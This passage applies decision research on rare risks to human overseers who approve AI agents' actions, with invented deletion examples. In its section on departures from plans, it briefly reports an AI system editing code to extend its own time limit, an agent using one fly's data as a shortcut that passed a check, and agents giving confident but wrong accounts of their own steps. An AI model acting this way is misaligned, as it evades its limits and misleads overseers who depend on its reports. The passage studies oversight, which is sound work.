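The wavy recency effect may not carry over to most overseers. In *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017), Plonsky and Erev report that rare losses produce the effect when people see the results of both options, but not when they see only the result of the one they chose. Overseers usually see only the result of their choice, and a bad experience can then count too much instead of too little. This is called the hot-stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove lid and may never go near one again, even a cold one.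 Similarly, an overseer who bans an agent from deleting files after one accident will never collect the evidence that might justify lifting the ban.

### A few remembered cases

Another explanation is that people rely on only a few of their experiences, which need not be the latest. In its simplest form, the rule has three steps:

1. Recall *k* past rounds at random.
2. For each option, average what it paid in those rounds.
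3. Choose the option with the higher average.

In symbols, the person chooses the option *j* with the largest value of

M_j = [x_j(t₁) + x_j(t₂) + … + x_j(t_k)] / k,

where x_j(t) is what option *j* paid in round *t*, and t₁ to t_k are the rounds that come to mind. The simulation by Mason and colleagues was a version of this rule with *k* set to 3.

Most sets of *k* memories will contain no rare event if (1 − p)^k is greater than one half. Erev rearranges this as

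k < log(0.5) / log(1 − p).

For an event with a 5 percent chance, the limit is 13.5, so someone who recalls 13 or fewer cases will usually recall none in which it happened. For a one-in-1,000 event, the limit is 692. The formula is the same as the one for sampling error, except that *k*, the number of cases a person uses when choosing, replaces *n*, the number they have experienced. More experience increases *n* but may not increase *k*.

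If people recall five rounds, the rule fits one of the repeated games but not another. In the game with a 10 percent chance of losing 32, someone who recalls five rounds will remember no loss 59 percent of the time, and will then gamble. One remembered loss makes the average −6.4 and puts them off. The players gambled 60 percent of the time. In the game with a 15 percent chance of losing 20, recalling five rounds would lead to gambling 44 percent of the time, but the players gambled 74 percent of the time. Recalling two rounds would give 72 percent. The number of memories must therefore vary between people or tasks, and a rule with an adjustable number is easier to fit to results after the fact. A better argument for the rule is that, according to Erev, models based on small samples did best in a series of competitions to predict people's choices.

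According to Erev, people ignore most of what they have seen because they look for the past situations most like the present one, and there are often few of them. In his example, a button repeatedly pays −1, −1, −1, +2. After 15 rounds its average is −0.4, so someone who used all the evidence would avoid it. But someone who notices the pattern will press it in round 16, relying only on the three earlier rounds that also followed three losses.

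The same habit could produce the wave. Suppose a gamble pays 1 point 90 percent of the time and otherwise loses 10, and people judge similarity by the last three outcomes. By round 64, someone who has just seen three wins can expect about 44 earlier rounds that also followed three wins. If one of the last three outcomes was a loss, they can expect fewer than five earlier rounds that followed the same sequence. Such a small set often contains no loss, so the chance that the gamble looks profitable rises from about 50 percent to 59 or 60 percent. People would therefore be more willing to gamble soon after a loss, because they have little experience of what follows one.

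An overseer might recall only the last few times this agent cleaned up this folder and ignore hundreds of other approvals. That is sensible if the risk of harm depends on the folder. If it depends on something the overseer can't see, such as whether a backup ran overnight, ignoring the other approvals only discards evidence.

### How much a sample can establish

Even a perfectly representative sample leaves some doubt about the true probability. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, argue that this doubt explains part of the gap. They focus on statistical confidence, which is the probability, given the sample, that a particular option has the higher expected value.

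In their example, a manager can keep an old product that returns $2 million or launch a new one. Of five other firms that launched the new product, one made $12 million and four made nothing. The launch has the higher average return if its chance of success is above one in six, or 16.7 percent. If the manager begins by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence) gives a 26 percent probability that the true rate is below that. Someone who reads that the success rate is exactly 20 percent has no such doubt, so the manager has more reason to keep the old product, even though both have the same 20 percent figure.

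To measure the effect of this doubt, Klingebiel and Zhu ran two experiments, with 214 students and 299 online workers. One group drew samples, a second read a record of someone else's draws, and a third read the same frequencies presented as true probabilities. The difference between the second and third groups made up 33 percent of the gap between the first and third. The other two thirds came from drawing a sample rather than reading one, but that difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. The draws stayed on the screen, so forgetting can't have played much part.

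Statistical confidence doesn't always favour the option people would choose if they neglected the rare event. Depending on the sample, it can widen, narrow or reverse the gap, which may help explain why well-controlled studies disagree. Among experiments in which people sampled every outcome, Klingebiel and Zhu list one with a gap, three with no significant gap and one with a reversed gap. They also note that people often don't know which outcomes are possible when they sample. When experimenters told them, people underweighted rare events only slightly, or even overweighted them.

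Even a long harmless record is weak evidence about the rate of a very rare harm. In the invented deletion example, approving everything loses time if the harm rate is one in 1,000 and saves time if it is one in 5,000. The chance that an overseer's first 300 approvals are all harmless is 74 percent at the higher rate and 94 percent at the lower one, so such a record barely helps the overseer tell which rate is the true one.

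### Where more cases help

Sampling error shrinks as cases accumulate, and the cases can come from more than one person. Suppose 100 overseers at a company each approve 300 deletions, and 1 deletion in 1,000 is bad. About 74 of the overseers will see no bad deletions, but their combined log of 30,000 approvals should contain about 30.

For still rarer events, developers can search for cases deliberately. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that reliably measuring the frequency of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses takes around a million ordinary samples, nearly all of them uninformative. It proposes shifting the sampling effort while the model is still generating responses, so that rare behaviour turns up sooner. Anyone who learns from cases found this way also needs to know how rare they are in normal use, or they will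 think the harm is common.

Seeing more cases helps an overseer much less if they decide from a few memories. Suppose one in every 1,000 approvals leads to a bad deletion. An overseer will have seen about one bad deletion after 1,000 approvals and about ten after 10,000. If they recall 20 approvals at random, the chance that none of them is a bad one is about 98 percent in both cases. That overseer needs a harm rate calculated from the whole record, which they would get as a description.

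## Whether an agent's plan, prompt or summary is a description in the experimental sense

A harm rate calculated from a company's whole record would give overseers what readers get in the laboratory, which is a possible outcome and its probability. None of the plans, prompts and summaries described so far contained one. It is therefore uncertain whether findings about people who read gambles apply to people who read an agent's text. The argument that they do has three steps:

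1. Overseers learn about the outcomes of an agent's actions by reading text.
2. People who read about a rare outcome give it more weight than its probability warrants.
3. Overseers therefore give rare harms too much weight and refuse too many actions.

The argument works only if the text that overseers read is like the text in the experiments. Almost everything an agent writes is a description under Hertwig and colleagues' broad definition, but the evidence for overweighting comes only from complete lists of outcomes and their probabilities.

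### What the text leaves out

"A 10 percent chance of losing 32, and a 90 percent chance of losing nothing" lists every possible outcome, and the reader knows the list is complete. "Delete old build files" only names an action, so the overseer has to work out what might follow, how likely each result is and how bad it would be.

Plans are longer but have the same weakness. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners about the plans they get from coding agents. The practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood their request, not whether its plan would work. Sometimes the plan didn't contain the facts needed to judge whether it would work. One plan was impossible to carry out because of a network restriction it overlooked, which was recorded only deep in another team's wiki. Another practitioner said some constraints existed only "in someone's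 head".

The experimenter who writes a gamble knows every outcome and usually doesn't care which option people choose. An agent's text comes from the system under review, so if the agent has misread the files, its description of them will probably repeat the mistake. Davidov's agent had wrongly concluded that the photo folder was empty, so a prompt written just before the deletion would presumably have described the folder as empty too.

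Text can also mislead without being false. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of Colgate's slogan that 80 percent of dentists recommended its toothpaste, which didn't mention that the dentists could recommend several brands. An agent's description, such as "Free up 4 GB of disk space", could also be accurate but leave out that the 4 GB includes the only copy of a file.

Asking the agent to explain itself may not help. Passi and Singh warn that agents' accounts of their own steps are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who use agents at work. One developer estimated that an agent is wrong about why it did something 10 percent of the time, and still sounds confident.

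An approval decision also differs from a laboratory choice because the overseer reads about only one proposal, while a reader in an experiment compares two described options, such as the gamble and the sure loss of 3. The overseer has to imagine what would happen if they refused the proposal. The work may stop, they may have to do it by hand, or the agent may try a riskier route. The overseer can also look inside the folder, which a reader in an experiment cannot do. Even if the laboratory effect has the same direction in approvals, there is little reason to expect it to be the same size.

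Summaries differ from plans and prompts because they concern the past. "Deleted 212 files, no errors" reports one result, like a record of a single draw from a gamble. It is closer to the records of other people's draws that one of Klingebiel and Zhu's groups read than to a list of possible outcomes. A reader would need many summaries, all accurate, to estimate how often such jobs go wrong. Reading the full record instead is seldom practical. In an example from Passi and Singh, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

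### Harms that nobody mentions

Prospect theory's weighting function takes a probability as input, so it can't predict how people treat a harm that the text doesn't mention. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) can. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely.

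In support theory, each hypothesis has a certain amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If either A or B must be true, but not both, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s(A) is the support for A. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, illustrate the theory with causes of death. "Homicide" covers the same deaths as "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", but the longer description generally gets at least as much support. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities is called unpacking. It may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make familiar ones more prominent.

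Suppose, using invented numbers, that an overseer sees 95 units of support for "this deletion is harmless" and 5 for "something will go wrong". The judged probability of trouble is 5/100, or 5 percent. If the prompt instead lists a lost file, a broken program and other kinds of trouble, support for trouble might rise to 10. The judged probability would then be 10/105, or about 9.5 percent, even though the deletion is the same.

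People give less weight to possibilities that aren't named individually. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 Stanford students and staff about college students who had each taken a particular course. For each student, participants separately judged the probability of four majors: economics, political science, psychology and sociology. They knew that these were the only possible majors, so the probabilities should have added up to 100 percent. For all but seven participants, they added up to more. When people considered economics, they apparently didn't give full weight to the three majors included in "not economics".

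Koehler and colleagues also found that people discount the unnamed alternatives more when the evidence for the named possibility is stronger. They modelled this as

w = 1 − b × s(A),

where *w* is the share of their support that the unnamed alternatives keep and *b* is a positive constant. Say that the alternatives to "only junk files will disappear" would have 2 units of support if the prompt listed them, and that *b* is 0.1. If the prompt gives the junk-file hypothesis 4 units, the alternatives keep 60 percent of their support, and the judged chance that something else happens is 1.2/5.2, or 23 percent. A more convincing prompt that gives it 8 units leaves the alternatives with 20 percent of theirs, and the chance drops to 0.4/8.4, or about 5 percent. Without any discounting, it would have dropped only from 33 to 20 percent. If agents' text works like the evidence in these experiments,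 a convincing prompt would make the overseer less likely to think about other outcomes at all.

Older research tested omission directly. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into categories. If a researcher removes some major categories, people who estimate how often each kind of fault occurs should put the missing share under "all other problems". Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), found that people were largely insensitive to what was missing. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), found that doctors who read brief clinical cases also discounted possibilities that the description didn't specify. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened fault tree, but they still didn't fully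 correct for the missing causes. Experienced developers would probably also notice more unmentioned harms than beginners, but not all of them.

Adding detail can also make an event seem less likely. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 students short scenarios, including one about a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that she hated "some types of pets". For others, the question first named an example, either a likely one (tarantulas) or an unlikely one (horses). Across the scenarios, the average estimate was 56.2 percent with no example, 57.3 percent with a likely example and 44.6 percent with an unlikely one. The original version of support theory can't explain this drop. A prompt that warned of "a disk failure or some other problem"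 might therefore worry an overseer less than one that warned of "a problem", if a disk failure seemed unlikely. The safest reading of the evidence is that naming a harm raises its judged probability when the reader had overlooked it and finds it believable.

These studies suggest that overseers can neglect a harm because they haven't thought of it, as well as by underweighting one they know about. Barron and Yechiam's students underweighted a known risk, gambling even though they overestimated the chance of a loss. A harm that an overseer hasn't thought of has no influence on the choice, however likely or serious it is.

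In the invented deletion example, approving saves one minute but loses 2,400 minutes once in 1,000 times. Someone who treats that chance as one in 4,000 expects to lose 0.6 minutes and approves. If the possible loss were 5,000 minutes, the same person would expect to lose 1.25 minutes and refuse. Someone who hasn't thought of the loss would approve in both cases. Employers could tell the two errors apart by checking whether approvals fall as the possible loss grows. They could also ask overseers, before each decision, what might go wrong, though the question may bring the harm to mind.

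When a text omits a rare harm, some readers are in much the same position as a person in the laboratory who has drawn only zeros, because neither knows that a loss is possible. Overseers who judge from text may therefore ignore rare harms, as common sense would suggest, because the text never mentioned them. The laboratory finding about described risks is not evidence against this, since readers in those experiments always saw the rare outcome in print.

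### One deletion in three wordings

Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of old website files. Approving saves one minute, but the folder has a 1 percent chance of containing work that exists nowhere else. If recreating that work would take an hour, approving saves 1 − 0.01 × 60 = 0.4 minutes on average, so the overseer should approve. If it would take a 40-hour week, approving loses 0.01 × 2,400 − 1 = 23 minutes on average, so the overseer should refuse.

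| Wording of the prompt | Likely weight of the loss | Decision if the loss costs an hour | Decision if the loss costs 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old website files" | None, if the reader doesn't think of it | Approve (right) | Approve (wrong) |
| `rm -rf ~/sites/old` | Depends on what the reader knows | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| "Delete ~/sites/old. There is a 1% chance of permanently losing work that exists nowhere else." | About 4% | Refuse (wrong) | Refuse (right) |

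The friendly label "clean up" suggests that the files are worthless, since people don't usually clean up things they want. An overseer who believes this will approve the action, however serious the loss might be.

The raw command specifies the action exactly. "rm" means remove, "-r" includes everything inside the folder, and "-f" suppresses any request for confirmation. It doesn't describe the outcome, so its effect on the overseer depends on what they already know. A developer who remembers putting a client's original photographs in that folder can quickly see the danger. Someone who can't read the command might refuse because it looks alarming, or approve because they assume the agent knows best. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often trusted agents in areas they didn't know well. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after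 checking every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

With the explicit warning, the overseer is in nearly the same position as someone reading a gamble's odds in a laboratory experiment. The 1992 formula gives a 1 percent chance of a loss a weight of about 4 percent, so the risk of losing an hour's work counts as 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. This exceeds the minute saved, so the overseer refuses a deletion that was worth approving. The friendly label and the warning produce opposite errors, even though both are text about the same deletion.

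It is also unclear where the warning's 1 percent comes from. If the agent supplies it, the number is an estimate by the system under review. A figure from the company's records would be more trustworthy, but it would apply to deletions in general and might be far too high or too low for this folder.

### When the work departs from the plan

Even a plan that listed every outcome with its probability would describe only what the agent intended to do. Passi and Singh attribute the goal-plan-execution gap to the discretion users give an agent when they delegate work. The agent keeps using that discretion when it meets errors, missing information or limits. They cite an early system from Sakana AI that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When an experiment ran too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiment faster.

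An agent can depart from its plan without the result showing it. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers tested whether an agent could compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

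This changes the risk that an overseer accepts when approving a plan. Imagine that a plan carries a 1 percent risk if the agent follows it, and that in 5 percent of runs the agent departs from it in a way that raises the risk to 20 percent. The overall risk is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

Even an overseer who weighted the stated 1 percent correctly would be using about half the true figure. Nobody has a general estimate of how often departures from a plan matter, but Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which found that the agents often strayed from the plans they had been told to follow.

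Some developers nevertheless use the plan as evidence of what the agent did. Dhanorkar and colleagues, whom Felder and colleagues cite for this finding, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. When reviewing the agent's work afterwards, five of them treated the plan as a faithful proxy for that work and judged its quality partly by how good the plan looked. One said of the agent's work after planning, "I don't care what it does in between." Checking a plan takes much less time than checking code, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Other developers were stricter, including one who read and approved every line of code for serious projects.

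Felder and colleagues found the opposite kind of reliance in their own interviews. Six of the 10 practitioners skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through with little review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Skimming either the plan or the code can be reasonable if the other is checked, but someone who skims the plan expecting to check the code, and then skims the code because the plan looked sound, hasn't properly checked either.

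Both studies are small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The interviews can show that people use these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are among overseers in general.

### Four combinations of description and experience

Hertwig and Wulff divide people who face a risk into four groups, by whether they have a description of it, experience of it, both or neither. Their main example is the decision to vaccinate a child. The table applies their scheme to overseers, and text counts as a description only if it mentions the rare harm.

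| What the overseer has | Example | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | A new user whose first deletion prompt states a 1% chance of permanent loss | Gives the harm too much weight and refuses too often |
| Experience only | Someone who has approved 300 deletions from friendly labels and seen no harm | Gives the harm too little weight and approves too often |
| Both | The same experienced person, who now reads the 1% warning | Depends on whether the warning or the harmless record has more influence |
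| Neither | A new user who reads "Clean up old website files" | The gap makes no prediction; the user may not think of the harm at all |

An overseer who reads all day may still not belong in the top row. If the prompts list no harms, a beginner starts with neither description nor experience, and gradually gains experience as approvals pass without trouble. The three-step argument assumes that overseers have only descriptions, but this may be true of few of them.

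For people who have only a description, the prediction depends on which risks it includes. Hertwig and Wulff point out that a parent who reads only about rare reactions to a vaccine may overweight those reactions and decide against it. A table that also gives the rare harms of going unvaccinated should lead the parent to overweight both sets of risks, so the overweighting would no longer count only against the vaccine. Similarly, a prompt that gives only the risk of approving an action would push overseers towards refusal. The push should be weaker if the prompt also gives the risk of refusing, such as leaving a security flaw in place for another week.

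For people with only experience, the hot-stove effect can reverse the prediction if an early approval goes badly wrong.

Hertwig and Wulff reserve "neither" for deep uncertainty, such as scientists faced when COVID-19 was first reported and nobody had reliable figures. They write that research on the gap does not address such cases, in which people fall back on simple rules and comparisons with things they know. The new user's ignorance is usually less deep, because someone may know what is in the folder and the user could find out by asking or looking. But the user has to suspect that there is something to find, and the friendly label gives them no reason to.

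When overseers have both a description and experience, the two can support different decisions, as when an overseer reads a warning but has already made 300 harmless approvals. Hertwig and Wulff report that experience often has more influence than description, and that a warning has less influence when it comes after a series of safe outcomes than when it comes at the start.

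## How a run of harmless approvals competes with a written warning

Suppose an overseer has approved 300 deletions without visible trouble, and then reads that each deletion has a 1 percent chance of destroying irreplaceable work. The overseer has some reason to doubt the warning. If the figure were right and every loss were noticed, the chance of 300 clean approvals would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The same record would be hardly any evidence against a warning of one in 1,000.

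A few experiments give people both a description and experience, which puts them closer to the position of an overseer who has used an agent for some time.

### Fifty safe clicks, then a warning

In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) tested whether it matters if people read a warning before or after a run of safe outcomes. They had 62 students choose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 10 cents. The other usually paid 13 cents but had a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Some students read a warning about the $15 loss and its probability before their first click. The rest read it after click 50, along with a note that the risk had been there from the start. The researchers were interested in the large majority of people who never experience the event a warning describes, so they left the four students who lost the $15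 out of the analysis.

From click 51 on, everyone had read the same warning. Yet in the second half, students who got the warning early chose the risky button 44 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent for those who got it late. Perfectly consistent reasoners in the two groups would have judged the risk alike, because under Bayes' theorem the order of the evidence makes no difference.

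That difference was only marginally significant. Students with the early warning had also seen fewer of the risky button's 13-cent payments, because they had avoided it, and this could have explained the difference. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 67 new participants and showed them the results of both buttons after every click. Everyone in the analysis had seen the same 50 pairs of safe outcomes, but the difference was larger, at 53 percent against 80 percent.

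In the first experiment, the students who received the late warning had been choosing the risky button 84 percent of the time. After the warning, they chose it about 20 percentage points less often, but still more often than the students who had known about the loss all along.

Part of the difference came from habit. People tended to repeat their recent choices, and the late group had spent 50 clicks getting used to the risky button. Barron and colleagues estimate that this habit produced about four fifths of the difference at click 51 but almost none by click 100. They attribute the part that lasted to primacy, meaning that people gave the warning more weight when it was the first thing they learned.

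The early warning lost its advantage when people didn't act on it straight away. In another version, 60 participants only watched the two buttons' outcomes for the first 50 rounds and then began choosing. The timing of the warning no longer made a significant difference, and even people who had read it at the start chose the risky button 77 percent of the time. If a company warns new staff about an agent's deletions and then has them watch the agent work for a month, the warning might have much less effect by the time they give their first real approval.

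Not all of this extra risk-taking was error, because the late warning left people closer to the choice with the higher expected value. The risky button paid 0.999 × 13 − 0.001 × 1,500 = 11.5 cents on average, compared with 10 cents for the safe one. Barron and colleagues defend the early warning on different grounds. They gave 50 more people a full description of both buttons and asked them to commit to 100 plays in advance. Of those who had to pick one button for all 100, only 28 percent picked the risky one. They conclude that an early warning moves people towards what they would want if they had the full facts. But people who read about a rare loss may give it too much weight, so their choices aren't an obvious standard either. An overseer who refuses hundreds of useful actions because of an early warning also loses the benefit of those actions.

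Barron and colleagues found a similar pattern in the history of cisapride, a stomach drug. After the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest type of warning for the label in 1995, use fell by 17 percent among first-time users but rose by 2 percent among repeat users. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because a patient who has taken a drug safely for a year may really be at lower risk than a new one. The risk can also really be lower for an overseer whose agent always works on the same well-understood folder.

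### When the odds stay in view

A single warning is easy to forget. Participants in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, by Erev, Ert and colleagues, didn't have to remember anything, because the gambles they chose between were fully described. In one problem, they chose 25 times between losing 1 for sure and taking a 5 percent chance of losing 20, which has the same average loss. They saw no outcomes for the first five rounds, and from then on they saw what both options had paid.

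Erev reports that 51 percent chose the sure loss before any feedback. After five rounds with feedback, 65 percent were taking the gamble, and 64 percent still were in the last five rounds. With gains in place of losses, only 29 percent were taking the gamble by the end, so feedback didn't simply make people bolder. They chose as if the rare 20 counted for too little, whether it was a penalty or a prize, even though they knew its exact probability. The near-even split before feedback also means that these readers showed little sign of overweighting the rare loss at the start.

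Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011), in *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, also studied people who had both descriptions and experienced outcomes. Adding a description that conveyed the same information as the outcomes did not change people's choices from experience.

Researchers disagree about why feedback has this effect. Erev and colleagues attribute it to learning. In their account, people consult a small sample of past outcomes and try to avoid the option they would probably regret a moment later. Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, argue that much of the change comes before any learning. In seven experiments with 540 people, they compared repeated choices between described gambles with and without feedback. When participants knew they would see the outcomes, they took more risks from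 their first choice. The researchers attribute this to curiosity when people see only the result of the option they chose, and to anticipated regret when they see the results of both options.

If curiosity does have this effect, it could influence even a new overseer, because approving an action is often the only way to find out what it does. But the experiments by Nasioulas and colleagues involved only gains, with probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent, so they don't test how people respond to a rare loss. A general taste for risk also wouldn't easily explain why so few of Erev and colleagues' participants gambled on the rare prize.

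*Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) reports two experiments in which people compared a described option with one they had sampled, as a patient does when deciding between a new medicine in a leaflet and a familiar one. Participants favoured neither option because of how they had learned about it, so they showed no sign of simply trusting what they had seen over what they had read. They also weighted probabilities in the same way for both options, although the weighting differed clearly between people who had only descriptions and people who had only samples. Tiede and colleagues suggest that people build a joint picture of the two options when they have to compare them.

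An overseer choosing between a familiar agent and a new one with a published failure rate might therefore weigh them fairly evenly. A warning about the familiar agent is different because it describes an option the overseer has already experienced, and may contradict that experience. Together, the experiments suggest that a description influences people most when they have not yet experienced any outcomes themselves and start making decisions as soon as they have read it. It influences them least when it concerns an action that has already gone well many times.

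### A check that costs one click

An overseer has to read a warning before they can weigh it. In *Click Or Skip*, Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016) wanted to know why people skip even very quick checks. Their example is a lorry driver who set out from Turkey for Gibraltar in 2008 and arrived at Gibraltar Point, a nature reserve on the east coast of England. Checking the route before making this 1,600-mile mistake would have taken one click on the "show route" button.

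They modelled one experiment on an online car-rental contract that occasionally contains hidden charges. In each of 100 rounds, 48 participants, mostly students, pressed either "Continue" or "Check". Pressing "Continue" won 2 points 90 percent of the time and lost 11 points otherwise. Checking cost 1 point but cancelled any hidden charge, so it won 1 point 90 percent of the time and lost 1 point otherwise. The average payoffs were

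Continue: 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 11 = 0.7

Check: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8.

Checking was better on average but worse in nine rounds out of ten. Participants didn't know these figures beforehand, but after each round they saw what each button would have paid.

In the first round, 71 percent of people checked. That fell to 54 percent in the second round and 23 percent in the third. Over all 100 rounds, people checked 41 percent of the time. Most evidently began by thinking that checking was wise, then dropped the idea after one or two checks found nothing.

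Laziness can't explain this, because both choices took the same number of clicks. People also checked too much when checking usually won points but lost them on average. In a problem modelled on reading text messages while driving, checking won 1 point 90 percent of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, while not checking always gave 0. Another 48 participants still checked 64 percent of the time. In both problems, people tended to choose the option that usually gave the better result. Roth and colleagues predicted these rates quite closely with a model in which people recall up to nine past rounds, a version of the small-samples rule.

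The most useful result for approvals comes from an experiment on how to encourage checking. Forty people could take a long shot, decline it, or first check whether it would succeed. Checking was worth 0.5 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the next best option, but people did it only 17.7 percent of the time. Reducing the points deducted for checking by 80 percent raised this to 27.3 percent. Keeping the original deduction but adding a bonus of 0.4 points for every check raised it to 60 percent. Each change increased the average value of checking to 0.9 points. The bonus made checking the best choice in 75 percent of rounds. With the smaller deduction alone, checking was never the best choice in any round, because guessing right without checking always scored higher.

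Making prompts quicker to read may therefore help less than expected, because nothing is wrong in nearly all cases, and reading even a short prompt still takes an overseer longer than skipping it.

The harm in the car-rental problem came once in ten rounds, for stakes of about half a cent a point. Serious harm from an agent is usually far rarer and more costly. Say that a harm has a probability of 0.001 and costs 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks. Reading a prompt takes 2 minutes and catches 90 percent of harms. (These figures are again invented.) The average loss per prompt is

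approving unread: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 minutes

always reading: 2 + 0.001 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 3 minutes.

Reading every prompt saves 7 minutes a time. Now take a reviewer who thinks back over ten earlier prompts and reads the new one only if at least one of those was harmful. The chance that none of them was is 0.999^10, or 99 percent. This reviewer's average loss is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 3 = 9.93 minutes,

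which is almost as bad as never reading at all. Cutting the reading time by 80 percent, to 24 seconds, would lower the loss only to 9.91 minutes, because the reviewer would still hardly ever read.

The calculation assumes that the ten remembered prompts are a random selection from the reviewer's past, that the reviewer knows about every past harm, and that one harm doesn't make another more likely. It also assumes that reading never leads the reviewer to refuse a harmless action and, optimistically, that the reviewer stays equally alert all day. Real reviewers don't follow such a crude rule. If harmful prompts were five times as easy to recall as harmless ones, the reviewer would read about 5 percent of prompts and lose 9.66 minutes on average. Under the original rule, the reviewer would have to recall nearly 700 earlier prompts to read half of all prompts.

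### What the approver gets to see

Participants in "Click or Skip" learned the result of their choice at once, but overseers often don't. A deleted backup matters only when a disk fails, perhaps a year later. A change to a file's format may break a report that another team runs. A silent defect, such as the altered scoring program that Sun and colleagues describe, may never be found. In all three cases, the approver experiences a job that finished without errors.

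If approvers hear about only one harm in ten, an action that does harm once in 1,000 times will seem to do so once in 10,000 times. After 1,000 approvals, 90 percent of approvers would have heard of no harm, compared with 37 percent if they heard about every harm. The same underreporting affects the overseer who has 300 clean approvals and a warning of a 1 percent risk. If the warning is right, the chance of such a record is 74 percent instead of 5 percent, so the record is no longer a good reason to doubt the warning.

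People may give weight to safe outcomes even when those outcomes couldn't have revealed the danger. Barron and colleagues ran a version of their experiment, with 46 people, in which any $15 loss was deducted only at the end. During the game the risky button always showed 13 cents, whether or not a loss was coming. The first 50 outcomes therefore contained no information about the risk, and the warning made clear that the loss would come at the end. Yet participants who read the warning after those 50 outcomes chose the risky button 71 percent of the time in the second half, compared with 46 percent for those who read it first. Habit may account for some of this difference too. Hertwig and Wulff list delayed consequences among the reasons personal experience can be a poor sample of a risk.

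When an approval leads to harm, the overseer still has to work out which approval caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a similar problem in a naval battle game. Each of the 26 players played six games, with five aircraft and two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players decided how many aircraft to send to each task. They saw the final score only at the end of each game.

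The score depended heavily on when players sent out their defending aircraft. Sending them late and gradually worked best, while the timing of the attack mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players often kept the same defensive strategy and delayed their attack. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on too little defence and held aircraft back from the attack, without changing the defensive decisions that had caused the losses.

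This is a small study, and the researchers classified each game's strategy themselves. The players also had an easier task than many overseers, since they made at most seven decisions per game and always saw a score within minutes. Someone who approved 40 steps on Monday and finds a broken report on Friday has more possible causes to consider and older evidence to work from. They may well blame the deletion they hesitated over and overlook the settings change they approved without hesitating.

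### After one bad outcome

A single bad experience can change behaviour that many warnings have not changed. Hertwig and Wulff contrast two reactions in South Korea. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and after an alert about one of these tests, a journalist staying at a Seoul hotel found the guests eating breakfast as usual. Yet South Korea responded to COVID-19 faster than most countries, which many observers attribute to its mishandling of a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus.

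The players in the naval game also grew more cautious after heavy defeats, though not reliably after narrow ones. An overseer whose agent has just destroyed a week's work may likewise stop letting it delete anything. That could be right, but if it is an overreaction, the hot-stove effect can make it permanent.

For example, suppose an agent saves one minute each time it does a certain task, but once in 1,000 times it causes a harm that loses 500 minutes. Delegating the task saves 1 − 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 minutes on average, so overseers should keep doing it. But if 100 overseers each stop for good after the first harm they see, about 63 of them will have given up a worthwhile agent by their 1,000th task.

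An overseer who stopped after task 20 has seen one harm in 20 tasks, or 5 percent, which is 50 times the true rate of one in 1,000. They would need to see 980 more harmless tasks to bring their figure down to the true rate, and they will not see any. The 37 who carry on are wrong too, since they have seen no harm and may think the agent perfectly safe. But they keep collecting evidence, so an eventual accident can correct their mistake. Real overseers often relent, as the young drivers did in the months after a collision, so fewer than 63 would probably give up for good.

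A warning can have the same effect before anything has gone wrong. In the first experiment by Barron and colleagues, people with the early warning used the risky button less and so saw fewer of its good results. They lose little by this if the warning is accurate, but someone who believes an exaggerated warning and always refuses will never find out that it's exaggerated. The early warning also worked when the screen showed the results of both buttons, so avoidance wasn't the only reason it worked.

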